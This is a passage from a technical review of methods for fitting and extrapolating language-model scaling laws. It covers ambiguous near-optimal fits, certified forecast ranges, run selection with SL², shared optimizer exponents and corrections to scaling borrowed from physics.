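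The two-dimensional subsets won 47% of their comparisons with fixed-ratio subsets on the five releases with fully trained models, and 50% on all ten. At the standard target of 100, no fixed-ratio subset and almost no two-dimensional subset passed the threshold, so the test mostly compares designs that are too narrow to pass. With looser targets of 10,000 to 1,000,000, only the two-dimensional subset passed in many more pairs, and it won 56% to 76% of those. When both subsets passed, the fixed-ratio subset won slightly more often on the five releases.

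Kricheli and colleagues used a regression on the same comparisons to test whether a larger advantage in the spread of ratios goes with a larger advantage in accuracy. On the five releases, the fixed-ratio subset's relative error rose by 40% for each tenfold increase in the other subset's relative V/τ, with a 95% interval of 24% to 52%. On all ten releases, which add checkpoints from partway through training, the increase was 4%, with an interval from −10% to 21%. One release, with some ratios below 0.001 tokens per parameter, accounts for much of the difference, and leaving it out raises the 4% estimate to 28%. But the researchers tried that only after seeing the results. They had also changed their written protocol six times, four times in response to earlier results, and they report the disagreement between the two sets as a finding.

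For groups of models centred at 1 billion parameters or more, the estimate from the five releases is 28%, with an interval from −9% to 41%. The proof for a single ratio does not depend on model size, but these data are not enough to confirm that a wider spread of ratios improves forecasts for models this large.

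## Equally good fits that disagree far beyond the data

Varying model size and data separately makes the parameters easier to determine, but the fitting program still returns only one set of them. Mlodozeniec and Frei identify two problems with relying on that set. The program may stop before it reaches the best fit, which a more thorough search can solve. Even if the program reaches the best fit, other parameters may fit almost as well and give a very different forecast, and a more thorough search can't solve that.

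### Tests on four published sets of runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the additive law to four published sets of training runs, using the robust criterion from the first section.

| Set | Runs fitted | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |

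They started the optimizer from a grid of 3,125 points, close to the original recipe's 4,500, and kept the best result. They then used their own method, described below, to calculate the lowest possible fitting error. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above this minimum. A denser grid usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125, which does not contain those 32 points.

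Next, they searched for other fits that matched the runs at least as well as the returned one, and picked those with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. All the forecasts assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Between the two extreme fits, the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, because loss curves are nearly flat at this scale. The 240-run Chinchilla refit gives a loss of 2.03 at 10^23 operations and 20 tokens per parameter. Using 14 times as much compute lowers that loss by 4%, and using 146 times as much lowers it by 6%. A developer who wants to predict loss may find errors of this size tolerable, but one who wants to know how much compute a target loss requires may not.

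The factors of 14 and 146 also combine the two problems. If the program had found the exact minimum, no other fit would have matched it (apart from ties), and the range would have shrunk to a single curve, even if many fits were only slightly worse. Part of the width therefore reflects how far the program stopped from the minimum. To measure the ambiguity in the data alone, an analyst has to find the minimum first and then consider all the fits whose error is within a fixed margin of it.

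### Ten invented runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei use a synthetic example with ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 operations. The losses come from a power law whose exponent drops from 0.474 to 0.331 at 1.7 × 10^18 operations, with 2% random noise. They fit the single-variable law, a floor plus one power law, to these losses.

Starting the optimizer near each of the two slopes gave two different fits. Their fitting errors differed by less than 0.12%, and the better fit's error was provably within 0.02% of the minimum, so poor optimization does not explain why the fits differed. Yet at 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. At that scale, the forecasts from all fits with errors within 1% of the minimum ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

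The law that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045 there, far below the fits' whole range of forecasts. The fits fail because their formula, a floor plus one power law, can flatten only by approaching its floor, whereas the data flatten because the exponent drops. The near-optimal fits therefore level off while the true loss keeps falling. The true loss reaches 0.120, the lowest forecast, with about 19 times less compute than the fits imply.

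The example shows that near-optimal fits can disagree widely and still all be wrong in the same direction. Because Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data so that several different laws would fit well, we can't tell from it how common this is.

### Bounding the error over a box of parameters

Local optimization tests one set of parameters at a time, so it can't rule out a better fit somewhere else. Branch and bound, an older method from global optimization, tests whole regions of parameter values. For each region, it calculates a lower limit on the error of any fit inside it. If that limit is higher than the error of a fit already found, the method can discard the region without searching it.

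The method needs a quick way to bound the predictions in a region, and Mlodozeniec and Frei get one by changing the variables. For a law with one input x, let x_min be the smallest scale in the data, and define

s = ln(x / x_min), C = A·x_min^(−α), r = e^(−α)

The law then becomes

L(x) = E + C·r^s

C is the size of the power-law term at the smallest run, whereas A is its size at x = 1, far from any data. Since s is never negative for the runs in the data, raising E, C or r never lowers a prediction. For a law with several inputs, each power-law term has its own C and r, defined in the same way.

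Suppose E, C and r each lie between a lower and an upper limit. For every run, the prediction is lowest when all three are at their lower limits and highest when all three are at their upper limits. Two evaluations of the formula are therefore enough to bound each run's prediction.

If the measured loss lies between those two predictions, some fit in the box might match it exactly. If it lies outside, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer prediction. Summing the squares of these distances over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error in the box. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead apply the robust criterion to the logarithms of the losses, but the logic is the same. The bound can be lower than the error of even the best fit in the box, because the parameters that best match one run may match another badly. It gets tighter as the boxes get smaller.

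This invented example shows one split. The runs are at x = 1, 10 and 100, with losses of 3.00, 2.52 and 2.24. To simplify the arithmetic, the example uses base-10 logarithms, so s is 0, 1 and 2, and r is 10^(−α). The box has E between 1.95 and 2.05, C between 0.95 and 1.05, and r between 0.2 and 0.6. The widest side is r, so the method cuts it in half at 0.4. The table gives the range of predictions in each box.

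| x | Measured loss | Whole box | r from 0.2 to 0.4 | r from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.90–3.10 | 2.90–3.10 | 2.90–3.10 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.14–2.68 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.33–2.68 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.99–2.43 | 1.99–2.22 | 2.10–2.43 |

All three measured losses lie within the ranges predicted by the whole box, so its lower bound is zero and the method can't discard it. After the split, every fit in the first half is at least 0.05 too low at x = 10 and at least 0.022 too low at x = 100, so its sum of squared errors is at least 0.05² + 0.022², or about 0.0030. The centre of the second half (E = 2, C = 1, r = 0.5) predicts 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25, which gives a sum of squared errors of 0.0005. The method therefore discards the first half, which covers every exponent between 0.40 and 0.70 within these limits on E and C, and then splits the second half.

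At each step, the algorithm splits the box with the smallest lower bound and records the best fit found so far. It stops when that fit's error is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest lower bound among the remaining boxes. The true minimum must lie between those two numbers, so Mlodozeniec and Frei could tell how far the standard fits were from the best ones.

### From boxes to a range of forecasts

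Mlodozeniec and Frei use a similar search to find the range of forecasts. They first find the minimum error to high accuracy, then look for the highest forecast at a chosen scale among fits whose error is within a tolerance ε of that minimum.

The search starts again from the full set of allowed parameters but now takes the boxes in order of their highest possible forecast, which comes from the upper corner. It discards a box if the lower bound on its error exceeds the tolerance, ε, and splits a box that may still contain a near-optimal fit. It stops when every fit in the box with the highest possible forecast is within a slightly looser tolerance, ε + η, where η is a small margin that the analyst chooses. The forecast at that box's upper corner is the upper end of the range. No fit within ε can give a higher forecast, and at least one fit within ε + η reaches it. A mirrored search finds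 the lower end.

In the worst case, the number of steps grows as 1/η^d, where d is the number of fitted parameters. Halving the margin can therefore require 8 times as many steps for the single-variable law and 32 times as many for the additive law. Each search for the ten invented runs took at most 45 seconds. For the additive law, Mlodozeniec and Frei could bound the minimum error, but certifying forecast ranges at the small tolerances they needed required too much computation. They therefore estimated the ranges for the four published sets by local search from 20 starting points per set, so these ranges may be too narrow.

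The certified ranges also depend on the limits set for the parameters. In the synthetic example, the exponent could not exceed 0.71 and the floor could not exceed 1.1 times the lowest measured loss. The guarantee that no near-optimal fit lies outside the range applies only to fits within those limits.

### Tolerance and confidence

A certified range carries no probability, and the tolerance of 1% in the synthetic example was an arbitrary choice.

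Ordinary least squares offers a way to judge that choice. Under the usual assumptions (a correct formula, independent normal errors and a nearly linear fit), a 95% interval for a forecast contains the forecasts of all fits whose sum of squares S satisfies

S ≤ S_min·[1 + t² / (n − p)]

where S_min is the smallest attainable sum, n is the number of runs, p is the number of fitted parameters, and t is a critical value from Student's t distribution, about 2 when there are many runs. For ten runs and three parameters, the tolerance comes to 80%. A tolerance of 1% corresponds to an interval with only about 20% confidence, so the disagreement in the synthetic example appears well within what noise would allow.

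The same formula gives tolerances of 3% to 5% for the four published sets. A standard fit 2% above the minimum is therefore compatible with the data, but one 180% above it is not. Many of the alternatives that Mlodozeniec and Frei compared with the standard fit are also incompatible. The robust criterion would change these percentages somewhat, but probably not enough to make a 180% excess acceptable.

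A bootstrap interval shows how much the best fit changes when the data are resampled, while the near-optimal range shows which parameter values fit the original data almost as well as the best fit. With four times as many runs of the same kind, a bootstrap interval becomes about half as wide, but a near-optimal range with a fixed 1% tolerance stays about the same width. The bootstrap also gives an approximate probability, provided that the optimizer converges on every resampled dataset, which did not happen in the original Chinchilla analysis.

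The near-optimal range is calculated as if each measured loss were exact. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that each loss in their data comes from a single training run, and that another random seed would produce different losses and a different set of near-optimal fits. An analyst could account for both sources of uncertainty by running the certified search on every bootstrap copy, but a single search already takes too much compute for the additive law, and this would multiply it.

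### A forecast that held at 300 times the fitted compute

Delphi, one of the four sets, is known for a successful long-range forecast. Will Held and the Marin community, an open research project, built it to test whether results from small models can predict those of a much larger one. The scaling law predicted the final loss of the largest run to within 0.2%, according to Marin's information page for one of the models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that this run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens, using 10^23 operations.

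The factor of 300 is the ratio of this run's compute to that of the largest single run used for the fit. The forecast as a whole used more than 1/300 of this run's compute, because it required all 81 fitted runs. If those runs are spread evenly over their seven compute budgets, the ones at the highest budget alone used about 4% as much compute as this run.

Marin calls the forecast pre-registered, meaning the team fixed it before seeing the result. This matters when many fits are equally good, because a team that chose among them afterwards could pick one that matched. However, the claim is the team's own, and the model pages list neither the date of the forecast nor the predicted loss.

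Mlodozeniec and Frei found a wide range of fits to the same 81 runs, and Marin's forecast was much more accurate than a fit chosen at random from the edges of that range would have been. At about the scale of the large run, their extreme fits for Delphi differed by a factor of at least 14 in compute. On the Chinchilla refit, this factor corresponds to about 4% of the loss, while the forecast's error of 0.2% corresponds to only about 11% in compute.

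The wide range of forecasts is compatible with Marin's accurate one. Fitting error alone did not rule out very different forecasts, but Marin's procedure may have narrowed the choice in ways that the fitting error does not capture. Marin used a fixed recipe to set the model's shape, learning rate and other training settings at each compute budget, so the large model was a scaled-up version of the small ones. This makes a smooth trend more plausible, although it doesn't determine the floor or the exponents. A single accurate forecast also can't show how often the same procedure would succeed.

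A second case provides some evidence. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a later model with a different design, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to a summary accompanying the post, the run achieved a lower loss than forecast. This is still a forecasting error, but the summary does not give its size.

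Marin also used the suite to forecast scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These forecasts need two fitted curves, because accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 operations even while the probability of the correct answer improves. The first curve predicts that probability, and the second, fitted to other developers' models, converts it into accuracy. An accurate loss forecast doesn't test the second curve.

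### Choosing the next run

A range of forecasts can also help developers decide what to train next. If several fits give similar values for the existing runs but different forecasts for the large model, the most useful new run is one whose result would distinguish between them. *Spend Less, Fit Better* describes a method, SL², that chooses runs one at a time on this basis, taking their cost into account.

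The developer starts with a list of possible runs, their costs, and a target region of large models whose results the law should predict. SL² first selects the cheapest runs, about 2.5 for each parameter in the law. It then fits the law from 64 starting points and groups the solutions into basins, each of which is a separate valley of good fits. Each basin k gets a weight w_k, a forecast f_k and an uncertainty v_k around that forecast. For a single target, the total uncertainty is

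V = Σ w_k·v_k + Σ w_k·(f_k − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the forecasts. The first sum is the uncertainty within each basin, and the second is the disagreement between basins. For a larger target region, SL² averages V over all the targets.

For each run on the list, SL² estimates how much its result would reduce V on average. Within a basin, the reduction for a single target is

(covariance of the run's predicted result with the forecast)² / (noise variance + variance of the predicted result)

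A run therefore helps most if its result is uncertain for the same reasons as the forecast. A run helps to choose between basins if they predict clearly different results for it.

SL² divides the expected reduction in uncertainty by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4 and selects the run with the highest score. After the run, it refits the law and repeats until the budget runs out. The penalty for expensive runs is fairly mild, since a run that costs ten times as much needs only about 2.5 times the expected reduction to get the same score.

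Suppose two equally weighted basins give different forecasts for a large model, each run has noise of 0.01, and a new result changes only the basins' weights. If the basins' predictions for a small run differ by 0.005, half the noise, its result would reduce the disagreement term by only about 6% on average. If their predictions for a run with ten times the compute differ by 0.03, the expected reduction is about 80%. Dividing by 10^0.4 lowers the larger run's score to 32%, still above 6%, so SL² would choose it.

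The researchers tested SL² on eight tasks with 65 scaling laws in total, including laws for vocabulary size, learning rate and repeated data. All the runs had already finished, so they simulated choosing runs by hiding each result until a method selected that run. They compared SL² with random selection and with two standard methods from experimental design. D-optimality picks runs that best determine the parameters overall. V-optimality, like SL², picks runs that reduce the uncertainty of the forecasts, but it considers only the single best fit.

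The scores below are R² values averaged over the eight tasks. A score of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than always predicting the average of the held-out results. The researchers cut off scores below −1. The three budgets are 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of all the available runs for six tasks, and 20%, 35% and 50% for the other two.

| Method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
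|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| D-optimality | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimality | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain over D-optimality comes from choosing runs to improve the forecast instead of the parameter estimates. Considering several basins adds little on average, although it can matter in individual cases. For one law relating loss to learning rate and batch size, SL² reached 0.71 with 5% of the budget, compared with 0.57 for V-optimality. Fitting that law from 2,048 starting points, using only low-compute runs, led to many separate basins, and a low error on those runs did not reliably mean a low error on the large ones.

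The uncertainty measure has two parts, disagreement between basins and uncertainty within them, and removing the second lowered the score more on most tasks. On a task about sparse models, for example, the score at the smallest budget fell from 0.31 to 0.08 without the first part and to −0.07 without the second. Much of the uncertainty in these forecasts seems to come from the long, flat basin around a single solution, and less from disagreement between basins.

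At the largest budget, SL² also did better than fitting all the available runs, which scored 0.71 on average. If the formulas were exactly right, the extra data should usually help. A likely explanation is that the formulas are inexact and the many cheap runs pull the fit towards a trend that does not hold for large models. However, using only the more expensive half of the runs gave 0.61, so leaving out cheap runs does not explain the whole gain.

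*Spend Less, Fit Better* highlights an example in which SL² used 1% of the budget to find the best learning rate and batch size for a large model. Across the ten laws in that task, SL²'s average score was −0.66 at 1% of the budget and only 0.22 at 10%. Finding the lowest point of a loss surface is easier than predicting the losses around it, so the example does not show that 1% of the budget is generally enough for a forecast.

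SL² can only distinguish between explanations that the scaling law's formula allows. If performance changes abruptly beyond the pilot runs and the formula has no term for the change, all the basins may agree on the wrong forecast, and SL² will give low priority to a run that could reveal the change. The ten invented runs show a milder version of this problem, because every near-optimal fit predicted that the loss would level off. A run at a larger scale would have exposed the error, but the disagreement between the fits understated how informative that run would be.

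## Comparing optimizers with shared exponents

Most language models are trained with AdamW, which sets the step size for each weight separately. Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP are newer optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, and in small models they reach a given loss with less training. Developers of large models need to know whether that saving is a constant factor or grows with scale, but the two cases look alike over a short range of scales. If AdamW always needs 1.4 times as many tokens as Muon, their scaling laws differ only in a coefficient, whereas if that ratio keeps growing with scale, they differ in an exponent.

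### Separate fits for five optimizers

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, trained more than 250 models with these five optimizers. The models had about 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and belonged to two families, one based on OLMo and one on Llama, each with its own training text. Every size had runs at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. (With β at 0.28, these ratios give a V/τ of about 0.3 in the screening test of Kricheli and colleagues, so the design falls well short of passing.)

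They first fitted the additive law to each optimizer separately. To test how stable the fit was, they left out one run at a time, refitted the law, and reported the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Optimizer | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4966 ± 4612 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 1148 ± 133 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
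| Scion | 449 ± 541 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 58 ± 28 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
| Shampoo | 3580 ± 4024 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 96 ± 973 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 2175 ± 4723 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 75 ± 83 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |

The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because the refits share almost all their data, as the overlapping subsets of the Chinchilla runs do. The usual correction (the jackknife) multiplies the standard deviation by √(n − 1), which is about 5 for the 28 runs (seven sizes at four ratios each). AdamW's β is then 0.38 ± 0.2 and Muon's is 0.27 ± 0.16, so the fits do not show that the two exponents differ.

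In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) had earlier fitted the same law separately to AdamW and Muon, using 16 runs of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Their fits gave Muon a higher floor (1.81 against 1.73) and a higher α (0.19 against 0.16), whereas Volkova and colleagues found both lower for Muon. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter, the laws from Wen, Hall and colleagues predict a loss 0.002 higher for Muon than for AdamW, while those from Volkova and colleagues predict a loss about 0.1 lower. The 0.002 gap is smaller than the typical errors of the fits that produced it, 0.003 and 0.005.

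### One set of exponents for all optimizers

Volkova and colleagues propose a more restricted law:

L = E + A·(ρ_N·N)^(−α) + B·(ρ_D·D)^(−β)

All optimizers share E, A, α, B and β. Each has its own model efficiency ρ_N and data efficiency ρ_D, and both are 1 for AdamW. An optimizer with a ρ_D of 2 gets as much out of each token as AdamW gets out of two. An efficiency only rescales a coefficient, just as multiplying the Chinchilla model sizes by a constant did:

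B·(ρ_D·D)^(−β) = (B·ρ_D^(−β))·D^(−β)

In effect, the shared law lets A and B vary between optimizers but not the exponents or the floor. The fits across optimizers in the section on single-variable laws shared only the floor. The data determine only the product A·ρ_N^(−α), so the efficiencies must be defined relative to a reference optimizer.

Volkova and colleagues fit the five shared parameters to the AdamW runs, hold them fixed, and then fit two efficiencies for each of the other optimizers.

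| Optimizer | ρ_N, OLMo | ρ_D, OLMo | ρ_N, Llama | ρ_D, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 ± 0.06 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

The efficiencies are steadier than the separate coefficients because they depend on the local slope of the loss against ln D, which the runs determine much better than they determine β or B. For a small gap in loss between two optimizers, ln ρ_D is roughly that gap divided by this slope, β·B·D^(−β).

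The efficiencies depend on the law's inputs. When Volkova and colleagues replaced the number of tokens with running time on their hardware, Muon's advantage on OLMo moved from one term to the other. Its model efficiency became 1.22 and its second efficiency fell to 1.01.

### A worse fit and a better forecast

On the OLMo runs, the shared law's fitting error is 16 to 27 times that of the separate laws. If these are mean squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, the typical error in the predicted loss is about 0.4% with separate laws and 1.7% with the shared law. The fitted efficiencies imply that Muon's loss is about 2% below AdamW's in the smallest run and 0.4% below it in the largest. An error of 1.7% would be nearly as large as the first of these differences and larger than the second. The Llama fits are better, with typical errors of 0.6% to 0.8%.

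The misfit does not prove that the exponents differ, because AdamW's exponents and floor come from AdamW's runs alone. Compromise values fitted to all five optimizers together might fit each one better.

Volkova and colleagues also fitted both laws to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared law predicted better for every optimizer, with less than half the squared error. A restricted law can fit worse but predict better because it has less freedom to follow noise. The shared law has two free parameters per optimizer instead of five, so its forecasts vary less, and over a short extrapolation this can outweigh the error from a slightly wrong assumption. The test extrapolated to only twice the size of the largest OLMo model in the fit.

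### An exponent difference of 0.02

Suppose two optimizers have exponents that differ by 0.02. The ratio of their reducible losses (the losses above the floor) then changes with scale as N^0.02, which is a factor of 1.15 over a thousandfold range. With a shared exponent, this ratio is constant by assumption, however many runs go into the fit.

In this example, AdamW is assumed to follow the earlier law, 1.7 + 406·N^(−0.34), with ample data. A new optimizer has the same floor, an exponent of 0.36, and a reducible loss 10% lower at 1 billion parameters. The shared-exponent law is assumed to get that 10% exactly right. The saving in the table is how many times larger an AdamW model would have to be to match the new optimizer's loss.

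| Parameters | New optimizer's reducible loss relative to AdamW's | True saving | Saving under the shared law | Error in the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 10^10 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 0.0065 |
| 10^11 | 0.82 | 1.79 | 1.36 | 0.0059 |
| 10^12 | 0.78 | 2.05 | 1.36 | 0.0039 |

The true saving grows by half, but the shared law's loss forecast is never off by more than about 0.4%. The error shrinks at the largest sizes because less reducible loss remains. A developer who uses the shared law to decide whether to switch optimizers could still be badly misled.

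A held-out test can show whether the exponents differ if it compares the shared law with a version that keeps the shared floor and adds one parameter, the new optimizer's exponent difference. Separate five-parameter fits are a less fair comparison because they can be unstable enough to predict worse than the shared law even when the exponents differ. An analyst would fit both laws to the small runs and predict both optimizers' losses at several larger sizes. If the new optimizer's exponent is higher, the shared law should predict too high a loss for it at every held-out size, while the version with the extra parameter should not. If the exponents are equal, the errors should have no consistent sign, and the extra parameter should not improve the predictions.

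The sign of the errors matters more than their average size. With independent noise of 0.005 per run, it would take about five pairs of runs at one model size for an error of 0.0065 to reach two standard errors, even if the rest of the forecast were exact. In the test by Volkova and colleagues, doubling the model size would have changed the ratio of reducible losses by only 1.4%. Their result is therefore good evidence that sharing exponents stabilizes short forecasts, but it provides little evidence on whether the exponents are equal.

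Volkova and colleagues also analyse training in theory, using a quadratic loss with infinitely many directions, where a model of width d can use only the first d. Until the number of steps k gets large for the model's width, the data term shrinks as k^(−ω) under plain gradient descent and as k^(−(ω+1)) under an accelerated version, so the optimizer changes the exponent. The size term is the same for both, which fits the finding that ρ_N stays close to 1. To reconcile the data term with a shared β, they raise the theoretical loss to the power β/ω, which differs between optimizers. Such a transformation can turn any exponent into any other, so it gives no independent support for sharing exponents across optimizers.

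### Different exponents in random-feature regression

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, report a large difference between optimizers in a much simpler setting, random-feature regression. The network's hidden units have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs. The network's output is linear in these trained weights, so training is a linear regression. The model size N is the number of hidden units.

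The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, and the variance of the i-th dimension is i^(−(1+s)). A larger s concentrates more of the variance in the first few dimensions. Ramani and Jain take s = 1 as typical of natural language. The target is the output of another random network with 100 units. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the others slowly. The natural gradient rescales the directions to learn them all at the same rate. Ramani and Jain also tested simplified stand-ins for AdamW and Muon. For each optimizer, they fitted a single power law without a floor to five sizes from 200 to 5,000 units, using ten random seeds.

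| Optimizer | Exponent at s = 0.25 | Exponent at s = 1 | Exponent at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 ± 0.027 |
| Stand-in for AdamW | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 ± 0.043 |
| Stand-in for Muon | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 ± 0.022 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 ± 0.025 |

At s = 1, the exponents of 0.31 and 0.12 are too far apart for noise to explain. They differ because gradient descent stops early, after 2,000 steps at every size, while the natural gradient solves the regression directly. Given enough steps, gradient descent would reach practically the same solution and therefore the same exponent.

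The size of the shortfall agrees with this. With an exponent gap of 0.196, gradient descent falls behind by a factor of 25^0.196, or 1.88, between 200 and 5,000 units. At 5,000 units, Ramani and Jain found its loss 86% above the best attainable, a factor of 1.86. If gradient descent was close to the best loss at 200 units, unfinished training explains nearly all of the exponent gap. The power law also fits gradient descent poorly (R² of 0.81, against 0.996 for the natural gradient) because gradient descent's loss curve flattens as the model grows. Ramani and Jain therefore describe their exponents as those of training on a finite budget.

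Language-model training runs are also finite, so the effect could still matter. However, developers normally train larger models on more tokens, whereas this experiment used the same number of steps at every size. In the additive law, loss caused by too few steps belongs in the data term. At a fixed D it acts as a floor, and leaving the floor out of the fit lowers the fitted size exponent. The experiment is therefore evidence that optimizers differ in how fast they learn from data, but not that they differ in α.

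The result has other limits as a guide to language models. The hidden features never change, whereas a transformer learns its features, which may have some of the same effect as the rescaling. The stand-in for Muon leaves out momentum. The relevant baseline is AdamW, not gradient descent, although the gap between their stand-ins at s = 1 is still 0.145.

### Savings measured in language models

In transformers, the optimizer can change at least one scaling exponent. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measures how the number of dimensions that a network actually uses grows with its width. For one measure of that number, it reports exponents of at least 0.80 for Muon and at most 0.44 for AdamW across the learning rates with reliable fits. But these exponents describe internal capacity, and a model that uses more dimensions doesn't necessarily have a lower loss.

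Direct measurements of the saving disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's saving over AdamW fell from about 1.4 in their smallest models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. The shared law can't reproduce this fall. With the OLMo efficiencies and 30 tokens per parameter, it implies a net saving of about 1.8 at both sizes. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a steady compute saving of around 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A steady saving over so short a range is also compatible with slightly different exponents, since a sevenfold increase in size changes the saving by only 12% in the worked example.

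Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the training settings incorrectly, the saving quickly disappeared as models grew. The best settings also scale differently across optimizers. In one set of models in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the best learning rate falls with model size as N^(−0.52) for AdamW and N^(−0.42) for Muon. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon would make its learning rate 1.6 times too low after a hundredfold increase in size, and a tuning error that grows with size looks just like a lower exponent.

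Wen and colleagues tuned both optimizers carefully up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. They fully checked AdamW's settings at that size and found that the extrapolated ones came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they describe no such check for Muon. Under their scaling law for AdamW, savings of 1.4 and 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens differ by only about 0.012 in loss. Better tuning can also reveal an advantage that grows. One example involves a change to Muon's weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. According to its title, *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) traces most of the gain from this change to poor tuning of the baseline, but finds a small real advantage that increases with model size.

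Converting a gap in loss into a saving in tokens also depends on the estimated loss floor. For Wen and colleagues' smallest model, with 130 million parameters, Muon's lead over AdamW falls from 0.065 to 0.022 as the number of tokens rises eightfold. A curve fitted only to AdamW's four runs at this size has a floor of 3.11, and with it both leads correspond to AdamW needing about 1.4 times as many tokens to match Muon. AdamW's joint law for all sizes has a floor of 2.90 for this model, and with it the factor shrinks from 1.48 to 1.26.

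Ramani and Jain propose a direct test in which AdamW and Muon each train four transformers, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on ordinary text and on text with a flattened spectrum. They expect Muon's advantage to shrink on the flattened text. But they plan to fit a straight line to log loss against log size, with no loss floor, and to train every model on the compute-optimal number of tokens. The fitted exponent would therefore mix the effects of the floor, the size term and the data term. Over that tenfold range of sizes, a difference of 0.02 in α would change the ratio of reducible losses by less than 5%. Fixing the exponents from theory, as *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) does, constrains the fit more than sharing them, and would rule out a difference between optimizers from the start.

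## Exponents fixed by theory and priors on parameters

Theory can supply information about a scaling law that the training runs don't contain. Physicists have long used theory this way to study phase transitions, such as the one in which a magnet loses its magnetization at a certain temperature. Near a phase transition, many quantities follow power laws, with exponents called critical exponents. The pure power laws hold only for very large systems. Simulations cover small ones, so physicists fit a leading power law plus smaller terms called corrections to scaling.

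### Corrections to scaling in physics

In *Dynamic Critical Behavior of the Chayes-Machta Algorithm for the Random-Cluster Model*, Garoni, Ossola and colleagues (2011) simulated square lattices with between 16 and 1,024 sites on a side. The bonds in this model are randomly open or closed, and a parameter q controls how readily separate clusters form. Theory gives the model's main critical exponents exactly, though without rigorous proof, so they could check their fits by treating some of these exponents as unknown and comparing the fitted values with the theoretical ones.

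On a lattice of side L, the specific heat, which measures how strongly the energy responds to temperature, should follow approximately

C(L) = A·L^p + B·L^(p−ω) + K

where p is the leading exponent. The second term is a correction whose ω comes from theory, and K is a constant background. The table compares the fitted p with and without K.

| q | Exact p | Fit with one correction (K = 0) | Fit with both corrections |
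|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.4000 | 0.4152 ± 0.0015 | 0.4036 ± 0.0034 |
| 3.25 | 0.5013 | 0.4972 ± 0.0007 | 0.4988 ± 0.0044 |
| 3.50 | 0.6101 | 0.5945 ± 0.0039 | 0.6095 ± 0.0067 |
| 3.75 | 0.7376 | 0.7181 ± 0.0090 | 0.7856 ± 0.0237 |

At q = 3.5, the fit with one correction is four standard errors too low. Its correction has a coefficient of −0.017 ± 0.091, so an analyst would conclude that there was hardly any correction. The fit with both terms gives B = 2.96 and K = −3.51. On a lattice of side 64, these make the two corrections +4.3 and −3.5, compared with a leading term of 10.2. The corrections mostly cancel, and the remainder changes slowly enough with L that a slightly wrong leading exponent can absorb it.

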